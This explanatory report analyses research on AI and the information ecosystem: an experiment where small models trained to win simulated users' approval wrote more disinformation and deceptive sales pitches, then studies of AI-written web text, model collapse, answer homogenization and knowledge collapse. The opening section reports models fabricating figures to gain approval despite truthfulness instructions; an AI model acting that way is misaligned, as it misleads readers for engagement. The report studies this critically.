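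The researchers used two fairly small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

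For social media, the training worked like this:

1. The model read an article and wrote two posts. Its instructions were to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".
2. Twenty simulated users compared the posts, wrote down their thoughts and chose one to like. A single OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 20 from short character descriptions. One of the characters was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
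3. El and Zou kept the post that most of the users preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other.
4. They trained the model to make the winning text more probable, by minimizing −log(probability of the winning text, given the article).

This method is called rejection fine-tuning. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each of the 20 users had thought of the two posts, so it had information about why a post won as well as which one did.

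Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then compared the new posts with the articles and counted a post as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source article. The table gives the share of posts GPT-4o flagged.

| Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

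The headline 188.6% increase in disinformation comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Simulated users preferred Qwen's posts to those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time. Llama also became more popular with these users, but its disinformation rate fell by 28.9%. Averaged over the two models, the rate with text feedback rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%.

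Some of the errors were minor. In one example, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, said that at least 78 people had died. The untrained model's post gave no figure, and the post written after text feedback said 80. Part of Qwen's increase may come from including more numbers, which gives a model more chances to get one wrong. El and Zou also checked 20 of the judge's decisions about social media disinformation by hand and disagreed with two, which is a high error rate compared with a change of three percentage points.

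In sales and elections, every measure of misconduct rose for both models, though often only slightly. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the sales gain, Llama's rate of deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.41%, or about one more deceptive pitch in every 1,024. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation. This does not exaggerate the problem, because Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2%.

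El and Zou repeated the work with simulated users described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist campaign language again increased for both models under both methods, by 14% to 25%, making it the most consistent finding. Election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behavior became slightly rarer. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 77% with text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%, but fell by 12% with rejection fine-tuning. Qwen's two starting rates, 1.66% and 2.70%, probably differ because of chance variation in what it wrote, since it had not yet been trained on either audience.

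The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can make a model less accurate even when it is instructed to be truthful, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in real markets. The simulated users saw two posts and no article, so they could not catch an invented number. They also had no memory of earlier posts, and the simulation included no platform or regulator. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and may punish fabrication. They did meet one real restraint when they tried to tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task.

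How much these omissions matter depends on the market. Someone who buys a phone case because the pitch promised silicone will find out what it is made of when it arrives, and can return it or leave a bad review. But a reader who likes a post about a bombing will probably never check its death toll against the original article.

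## How much of the web is written by AI, and has it made the web less accurate?

Many site owners now use language models to fill their websites with text cheaply. By August 2026, AI had written or edited text on roughly a quarter of the public web pages that researchers can collect. Nobody yet knows whether this has made the web less accurate. The main test found no rise in errors, but it was probably too small to detect even a large one.

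### Three measurements

The nonprofit Common Crawl copies billions of public web pages roughly once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 of these collections, the latest from August 2026. The study left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words) and corrected its results for the mistakes AI detectors make.

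Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 collections for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, a US research organization. They reported the uncorrected share of pages that a detector flagged as AI-written. They also looked separately at pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. Its 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025 consisted of English pages that the archive had just copied for the first time, with at most one page per site.

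| Study | What it counted | Share with AI text | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, in any language, August 2026 | 23.6% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, by mid-2025 | 35% | No |

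All three studies counted AI-edited text as well as AI-written text, so a baker who has a chatbot rewrite a cake menu may count the same as someone who publishes invented news. Common Crawl can't collect pages that require a login, so figures based on it leave out much of social media.

### New pages and old ones

The Pew figures of 10% and 35% come from the same collection of pages, but the 35% covers only pages published since ChatGPT's release. The 10% is lower because much of the web is older than that. If 700 of 1,000 pages predate the release and 35% of the other 300 contain AI text, then 105 pages contain AI text, or 10.5% of the total.

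The 35% figure is less certain than the 10% figure because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology, these pages are not a random subset of the web.

The Pew figure agrees with the 35% from Dolezal and colleagues partly by luck. The Pew figure covers pages from more than three years, while the 35% covers sites that were new around the spring of 2025 and counts each site once, whatever its size. Counting sites instead of pages can change the result a lot. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, found 18 AI-written sites that shared one advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts between them.

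Some estimates for new material are higher still. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which estimated that AI wrote about half of new articles, a share that had held steady since about January 2025. But Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year over the previous two years.

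These two trends are compatible. If half of new articles contain AI text but only a quarter of existing pages do, each month's additions raise the overall share even if the share among new articles stays the same. Older sites can also switch to AI-written text. He and Govindan describe a car-maintenance site whose guides, after ChatGPT's release, all began with a scrap of formatting code that a language model had almost certainly left behind.

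The leveling-off could also come from detectors missing text written by newer models. In He and Govindan's data, the share of new sites consisting mostly of AI text peaked at 25.0% in the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% in early 2026. The free detector they used, Binoculars, missed every test site they made with five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

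### Why the estimates for all pages differ

The Pew sample contains only English pages, so its 10% is more comparable to Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8% for pages entirely in English than to their overall estimate of 23.6%. For pages with no English, they estimate 17.0%. Both teams relied mainly on the same detector, Open Pangram, so the choice of tool can't explain the difference between their results.

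The choice of pages explains some of the difference from Pew's estimate. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text and removed menus and other clutter before running the detector. AI text is about twice as common on pages with at least 300 words as on shorter ones, so dropping pages with little text raises the share. They calculate that without these steps the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. Pew's 10% is below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it.

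The rest may come from how readily each team's version of the detector flagged a page. On English pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5% and Pew's about 1%.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector looks for statistical patterns typical of AI writing. Open Pangram learned these patterns from examples of human and AI text. Binoculars instead measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Both methods miss some AI text and flag some human text as AI.

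A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI pages that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves unflagged. The pages it flags are a mixture of AI pages and human ones:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

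Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, use this formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen adjustment, to estimate how many scientific papers AI wrote.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 99% flags 1,000 of 10,000 pages. The true share of AI pages is then (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.09/0.71, which is 12.7%. That is about 1,270 pages, of which the detector catches about 913. It also wrongly flags about 87 of the remaining 8,730, for a total of 1,000. With error rates like these, correcting Pew's 10% would raise it by less than three points, which explains little of the difference between the two studies.

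False alarms make up a larger share of the sites a detector flags when AI text is rare. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are mostly AI text. A detector that caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the other sites would be wrong about roughly one in six of the sites it flagged.

Researchers can measure specificity quite well by running a detector on pages from before 2022, since almost every page it flags is a false positive. Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody knows which of today's pages contain AI text. In the example, the true share would be 10.1% if sensitivity were 90% and 18.4% if it were 50%. Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram on collections of text whose origin was known. It caught 72% of the fully AI-written text in one English collection but only 36% in the other languages, and most of that text came from older models.

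Their full method extends the formula to let error rates vary with language, page length and type of site. It also uses Binoculars as a second detector for pages containing English, although this detector was almost uninformative on real web pages. They give a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4% for August 2026, but the true uncertainty is wider. When they assumed that the detectors' error rates had not changed since 2021, the estimate rose to 27.7%. In a small trial that let specificity drift from month to month, it fell to between 9% and 22%, because more false alarms could then account for a rise in flags. They rejected the first version because it fit the data much worse, but they could not tell from the data whether the second or their preferred version was better. "About a quarter" is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it depends on the assumption that specificity changed only once.

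The correction works for large samples but can't establish who wrote a particular page. Detectors tend to mistake text that language models have memorized for text the models wrote, which is why He and Govindan's system misclassified a site that hosts the Bible. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

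### Few links, fewer readers

AI text is more common on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which scores a site highly if many other high-scoring sites link to it. On the most linked-to domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. On the least linked-to, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, 27.5% did. About 6% of pages on US government and university domains contained AI text, compared with 29.5% on .com domains.

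The share of pages is therefore a poor guide to the share of reading. Over the whole study period, the most linked-to domains held 4.2% of the pages, but someone who followed links at random would have spent about 30% of their time on them. Real readers also arrive through apps, search engines and chatbots, so the 30% figure is only a rough guide to what they read.

Search results are a closer measure of what people find. The researchers He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025 and found that 13.6% of the sites they could classify consisted mostly of AI text. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the questions. Bing ranked these mostly-AI sites only slightly below other sites, with a median position of 12 against 11. Google may filter more strictly. The Star reports that a separate analysis by Graphite found that people had written 86% of the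 articles in Google's results and that AI articles tended to rank lower.

Answer engines also draw on AI text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. All these shares are well below the 35% to 50% reported for new material, partly because search tools also return older pages. The shares count pages that appear in the results, which people may not read.

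### Six tests of quality

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI text. They calculated how much of the text in each monthly sample was AI-generated or AI-assisted, then checked whether measures of quality rose or fell with that amount. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, −1 means that one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The *p*-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated. The researchers counted anything below 0.05 as significant. They also surveyed about 300 US adults on each fear.

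| Fear | What they measured | Correlation with AI text | *p* | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | Similarity of meaning | 0.47 | 0.004 | 61% |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72% |
| False statements become more common | Share of claims that evidence contradicted | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Pages stop linking to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 70% |
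| Text becomes longer but says less | How far the text compresses | −0.02 | 0.89 | 61% |
| Individual styles disappear | Similarity of short letter sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83% |

Only the first two correlations were significant. The 75% figure for false statements may be a misprint, because the paper's shares for agreement, neutrality and disagreement on that question add up to 110%. If the shares for neutrality and disagreement are right, 65% agreed.

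### Could the accuracy test have missed a rise in errors?

To measure accuracy, GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people then searched for evidence for or against them. Each person checked five pages, so the sample was at most 250 pages, or about eight pages and 38 claims a month. If a tenth of all claims were false, chance alone would typically move the monthly error rate by about 5 percentage points.

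Suppose that human-written pages get 10% of their claims wrong and AI pages get 20% wrong. As AI's share of new sites rises from zero to 35%, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 13.5%. Over 33 months, this increase would produce a correlation of only about 0.2, because the error rate's random monthly variation is much larger. With 33 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the test would probably have missed the increase.

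AI text could also be no less accurate than human text, since people make mistakes too. In a small test of reviews of scientific papers, *Sem-Detect* (2026) found an average of 0.32 false claims per human review and 0.03 to 0.17 per AI review, depending on the model. But another AI model judged the claims, and reviewing one paper is a much narrower task than writing for the web. To find out whether AI pages are less accurate, researchers would need to check thousands of AI and human pages on the same subjects.

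### Did AI text cause the changes in meaning and tone?

AI text, the similarity in meaning between web pages, and positive tone all increased between 2022 and 2025, so they would correlate even if AI text had no effect on the other two. The number of electric cars on the road also increased, and it would correlate with how similar web pages are too. Anything else that changed steadily over those months, such as the kinds of site the Internet Archive collected, could have produced the same pattern.

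Comparing AI pages directly with other pages gives better evidence than the monthly trend. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than non-AI pages, and that their average score for positive tone was about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34). But the two groups may contain different kinds of site, and a business website will probably sound positive and resemble others in its trade whoever writes it. In He and Govindan's sample from Common Crawl, about 80% of the sites dominated by AI text had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of the others.

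To measure similarity, software turns each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then calculates how closely the lists match. Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that the result can depend heavily on the length of the texts. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservative comments on Reddit grew more alike after late 2022, but the difference between conservatives and liberals disappeared after a correction for length. Some software is much less sensitive to length, and Liu and Shu did not test the program that Dolezal and colleagues used. But longer pages are more likely to contain AI text, so length could account for some of the 33%.

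The test of style, by contrast, may have missed a real change. It compared which three-letter sequences appeared in each pair of pages, a crude way to recognize a writer's voice. Bestvater and colleagues found that dashes, which AI models use heavily, rose from about 6 to 11 per 10,000 words between 2023 and 2026 on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Extra dashes would hardly affect the three-letter sequences, though a reader might well notice them.

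### What the public believes

Most adults in the survey believed all six fears, though the evidence supported only two. Agreement was highest for the loss of individual style, even though the correlation was not significant. The narrowing of ideas did show a significant correlation, but agreement there was near its lowest.

The survey and the accuracy test also measured different things. The survey asked people whether they were personally encountering false information more often, while the researchers checked claims on newly published websites. Someone who sees more errors in chatbot answers or on social media could truthfully answer yes even if new websites were as accurate as ever.

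Attitudes toward AI probably also influenced the answers. Among people who took a side, those with an unfavorable view of AI's effect on society agreed with the fears 91% of the time, compared with 71% for everyone else. People who rarely used AI also agreed more often than regular users, 88% to 76%.

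## Does AI-written text make later models worse and human thinking more alike?

Visokay and colleagues point out that developers train the most widely used language models partly on filtered web text from Common Crawl, where about a quarter of pages now contain AI text. Experiments that discard the human text reliably produce model collapse, in which models trained on AI output lose accuracy and variety, but released models show little sign of it. There is stronger evidence that different models give similar answers, and people who write with AI help can also end up sounding more alike.

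### A copy of a copy

A normal distribution is enough to show how model collapse works. A researcher could measure the heights of 100 people and fit a normal distribution to them. The researcher would then draw 100 new heights from that distribution, discard the old ones, fit a new distribution to the new heights, and repeat.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, meaning the value that makes the sample most probable, is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. It tends to be slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With *n* samples and a true variance of *σ*², squared distances from the true mean add up to *nσ*² on average. Measuring from the sample mean instead lowers that total by *σ*², so

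expected estimate = (*nσ*² − *σ*²) / *n* = (1 − 1/*n*) × *σ*².

Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples per round, so (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* of the original remains after *t* rounds. After 100 rounds, about 37% remains with 100 samples per round and about 99% with 10,000.

A few runs in which the variance grows raise that average, and the median run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias, but the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. This happens because random errors multiply from round to round. For example, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the starting value. The mean also drifts. In simulations with 100 samples per round, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*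 (2024) found that the spread always shrank toward zero while the means ended at different values.

When models train on AI-written text, rare information disappears first. If one page in 2,000 mentions a local recipe and a model mentions it at the same rate, there is a 61% chance that none of 1,000 pages written by the model will mention it. In that case, a second model trained only on those pages cannot learn the recipe.

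### The experiment behind the alarm

In a paper published in *Nature* in July 2024, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue every passage in the training set and trained the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original. They measured each model's perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text.

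*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that perplexity rose and then leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's when training used no human text after the first round. The writing also drifted, and the next model in the series responded to a passage about medieval church towers by writing about "St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires". When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into each round, performance fell only slightly.

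The paper warned of "irreversible defects" from indiscriminate training on AI text, and newspapers compared the process to inbreeding. In practice, old human text remains available for training new models, so the main experiment, which discarded it, tested something close to the worst case. The 10% result already suggested that keeping old human text offers a good deal of protection.

### What happens when the human text stays

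Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new synthetic data to everything collected before. They worked out the mathematics for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If *c* is the first model's error, then after *n* rounds

error with replacement = *c* × *n*,

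error with accumulation = *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round 10, the new batch makes up only a tenth of the data, so its random errors move the fitted line a tenth as far and add a hundredth as much to the squared error.

| Round | Error if data are replaced | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
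| Limit | None | 1.64 |

Small language models showed a similar pattern. The researchers trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each one write a new set, and repeated the process. Later models got worse when the new stories replaced the old ones, but their error stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The original stories, which served as the "real" data in this test, were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

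A model's output can lose detail even when its error stays bounded. When the researchers trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces stopped showing details such as glasses.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies the same bell curve example. If the original 100 measurements stay in the pool, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, compared with 37% after 100 rounds in which each batch replaces the last. If every new batch includes some fixed share of fresh human data, however small, the estimates eventually converge on the truth, even when nobody can tell which data are human. But convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic, and it keeps slowing as that share grows. Estimates of the share of AI text in new web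 material run from about 35% to 50%, near that threshold, though a threshold for bell curves probably won't apply exactly to language.

Other assumptions lead to less favorable results. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) kept all the data but trained each model on a fixed-size subset, and found a gradual decline. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data.

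Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues identify eight definitions in a position paper, including error that grows without limit, any error above that of a model trained on human data alone, and the loss of rare material. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that keeps growing, so they saw the result as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

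Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that adding synthetic text to human text will not ruin future models. They expect some rare data to disappear, but say it is unclear how much or how fast. Several of the same people wrote this forecast, the accumulation experiments and *Collapse or Thrive*, so these are not fully independent judgments. Turgeman and Tirer, who work at a different university, separately reached a similar conclusion.

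### What filters and checks change

In the *Nature* experiment, each model learned from whatever text the previous one generated. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* reports that AI companies are more selective, using synthetic data to fill particular gaps in human data.

Selection helps most when a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model writes 1,000 short programs, of which 600 work, and automatic tests pass all 600 working programs and 2% of the 400 faulty ones. The developer keeps the 608 programs that passed, and the next model learns from a set that is 98.7% correct instead of 60%. *An Empirical Study of Validating Synthetic Data for Formula Generation* (2024) tested this approach with formulas that models wrote from plain-language requests. All four models tested did better after training on a smaller, checked set than on the full unchecked one, and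 GPT-4 improved only with checked data.

Such checks protect accuracy but not variety, since a model that solves every problem in the same way can still pass all the tests.

For ordinary web text, developers rely on cruder filters. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public training collection built from Common Crawl by removing unwanted sites, repetitive text and near-duplicate pages. For a stricter version, software scored each page's educational value from 0 to 5, and models did best on standard tests when the developers kept only pages scoring 3 or more. But training on the stricter version raised perplexity on tweets in African American English from 247 to 575, and on white users' tweets from 99 to 192. A filter can therefore improve average results while removing unusual kinds of writing, much of it written by people.

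Filters also miss some nonsense text. Some website owners run software that traps data-collecting programs in a maze of nonsense pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found one such page in FineWeb, containing the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch". The researchers recreated FineWeb's filters, which removed 97% of the archived maze pages. A fluent article with false claims would probably get through more often, because the filters check how text looks but not whether it is true.

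Cleaning web text is becoming harder in some smaller languages. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes collections of web text in South Slavic languages. In part of the 2024 collection, people checking the largest sites removed about 15% of the texts as low-quality or automatically generated, compared with 1% for 2021 and 2022. The researchers think text generators are the likely cause.

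### Have released models become worse?

Released models have kept getting better overall while AI text has spread across the web. This rules out a general collapse so far, but AI text could still have done some damage, hidden by the computing power and better filters that developers have added. To measure any damage, developers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without recent AI text.

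Language models' writing may already have become less varied. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models with human-written English news. The newer models used less varied grammar and vocabulary than the older ones, while the variety in human news writing stayed stable.

Training on sample answers and human preferences also pushes a model toward a narrow range of replies, so AI text on the web may not be the reason models give similar answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) examined public versions of models saved at different stages of training. The models moved most toward the answers other models give when developers trained them to imitate sample answers, after pretraining. A developer could therefore remove every AI-written page from the pretraining data and still get a repetitive chatbot.

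### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gathered 26,000 real requests with no single right answer. For 100 of these, the researchers compared 50 answers from each of 25 models, using software that scores how close two texts are in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers said that time is a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe phone cases.

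Comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests is an easy test, since two people describing the same phone case would also write similar things. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a harder one. It measured the similarity of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. In the original study, about 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so the similarity is real but smaller than it first appeared.

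Neither team had a sample of human answers. The river metaphor is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and people might choose it as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small online comparison with people but dropped it because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

Parikh avoided both problems by asking for single words and comparing the answers with earlier surveys of people. In the main test, 105 models answered prompts such as "Name a tree" up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

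Word frequency can't explain this. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but of the 828 answers for vegetables, 92% were "carrot" and only 4 answers were "potato". Counting exact matches also avoids disputes over how to measure meaning. However, the tasks are trivial, and a strong preference for "oak" doesn't prove that models would offer the same few arguments about housing policy.

Two studies had conflicting results on whether models are growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models had to list unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Parikh found no general trend after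 allowing for the difference between companies' larger and smaller models. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conformist, but Claude's recent versions became less so.

Patel and colleagues did not correct for length, which may account for part of the decline they measured. Liu and Shu's work on Reddit comments showed how much length can distort such scores, and *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that models released in 2026 write much longer answers than older ones.

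That study also found that each model has a fairly consistent style that differs from other models' styles. A reader who consults two chatbots may therefore get the same idea in different styles. For example, one may compare time to a river in a sentence, and the other may make the same comparison in a florid paragraph.

### Better stories, but more alike

Patel and colleagues recount an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which some people wrote short stories with AI-generated ideas and others wrote alone. Readers judged the assisted stories more creative and better written, but those stories were more similar to one another.

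Both findings can hold because a collection of stories can become less varied even as each story gets better. If 50 towns each ask a chatbot to name their summer festival, every town may get a better name than its committee would have chosen. But if 20 of them get "Riverlight", visitors can't tell those festivals apart by name. Each town gets the full benefit of its better name but bears only a small part of the confusion, so the loss of variety is partly an externality.

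The story experiment measured what people wrote with AI help, so it doesn't show that they would think more alike a month later without it. Sameness also matters less in some kinds of writing, such as tenancy agreements.

Writing assistants can also influence opinions. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) cites two experiments on this. Jakesch and colleagues found that biased language models influenced both the opinions people expressed in their writing and the views they held. Bhat and colleagues found that people may accept an assistant's suggestions even when they disagree with them overall. Readers will still take the resulting text for the writer's opinion, even though the writer's views changed less than the text did.

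### Why people settle for the default

Castro and colleagues built a mathematical model of how much effort users put into telling an AI what they want. In the model, people with common tastes simply accept the AI's first version, people with less common tastes explain themselves in more detail, and those with the rarest tastes do the work alone. Anyone who uses the AI ends up with something less distinctive than they would have made unaided. If the next AI is trained on these results, the loss can compound, which the researchers call a "death spiral".

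A simplified version, in which everyone gives the same amount of guidance, shows how the spiral works. Let people's tastes have a variance of 1. Each user gives the AI a hint, which equals their true taste plus a random error with variance *e*. The AI starts from the average taste and moves toward the hint by the fraction *v*/(*v* + *e*), where *v* is the variance of tastes in its training data. The results then have a variance of

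[*v*/(*v* + *e*)]² × (1 + *e*).

With vague hints (*e* = 1), the first AI moves halfway toward the hint, and its results have a variance of 0.50. An AI trained on those results treats unusual requests as less likely, so it moves only a third of the way and leaves a variance of 0.22. The next AI leaves 0.07. With clear hints (*e* = 0.1), the variance falls to 0.91 in the first round and then settles at about 0.89. Human tastes stay the same in both cases, which differ in how easily people can tell the AI what they want.

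In Castro and colleagues' full model, users can also respond to a blander AI by guiding it more or by no longer using it. Either response slows the spiral, and homogenization can then rise and fall in cycles. The researchers suggest that saved instructions and voice conversations could make guidance easier. Their model describes incentives, but they did not measure how many people would make the extra effort.

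### Ways to restore variety

Even a short instruction can make models' answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling images and should avoid clichés. The rewordings varied the language, and under the strongest ones the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labeling model could classify. But they did not clearly produce more ideas. The estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the labeling model could classify fewer answers.

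Companies can make such changes without users having to do anything. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had models reason in languages other than English. This generally made their answers more varied, and with several of the languages the quality was comparable. Hebrew and Tagalog produced more variety than French or Russian.

Other design choices make answers less varied. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found less variety when models filled in a machine-readable format than when they replied in prose. This does no harm when a program extracts the date from an invoice, because only one answer is right. It matters more when an app uses such a format to recommend books, because its users may see a narrower selection than if they had asked the chatbot directly.

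## Who will produce new knowledge if people ask AI instead?

Prompts can make a model's answers more varied, but they can't add facts that nobody has written down. People used to write down many such facts when they asked and answered questions in public. Since the release of ChatGPT, the number of new questions on Stack Overflow, once the main site where programmers helped one another, has fallen by about 99%. AI summaries have also reduced clicks from Google to websites. There is much less evidence on whether people now know less, or discover less, as a result.

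### What a private answer leaves behind

Suppose a boiler shows an error code after a power cut. Its owner spends an evening on it, finds that holding the reset button for ten seconds clears the code, and posts the fix on a forum. Other owners find the post, and one adds that the fix doesn't work on newer boilers. If the first owner had asked a chatbot, the heating might have been back on in two minutes. But the conversation would have stayed in the owner's account, and nobody else would have learned from it unless the AI company used it for training.

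When a homeowner works out how to heat a house and shares the solution, the help to strangers is an externality, because the owner only wanted a warm house. AI gives people the result they wanted without the work, so they have much less reason to do it. The possible long-run result is knowledge collapse, in which a community knows less and less because its members rely on AI instead of learning and contributing themselves.

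### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The model has five steps:

1. Each person estimates a general fact and a personal one. Getting the personal fact right is worth nothing unless the general one is right too, just as a doctor who has noted every symptom may still be unable to treat a disease that medicine doesn't understand.
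2. Each person decides how much effort to put into learning. Effort improves the personal estimate and, as a by-product, adds a little to the community's general knowledge. People ignore the by-product, because one contribution is too small to benefit the person who makes it.
3. AI offers advice about the personal fact. The more accurate the advice, the less a person gains from further effort, so people make less of it.
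4. The community pools everyone's by-products. Meanwhile the world changes, and some of what people knew goes out of date.
5. The next generation inherits what is left. If it inherits less general knowledge, personal knowledge is worth less, so people make even less effort.

The model measures general knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the community's error. If *X* is the precision today, *C* is the precision that everyone's effort adds, and *D* is the variance that change in the world adds, then

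1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *C*) + *D*.

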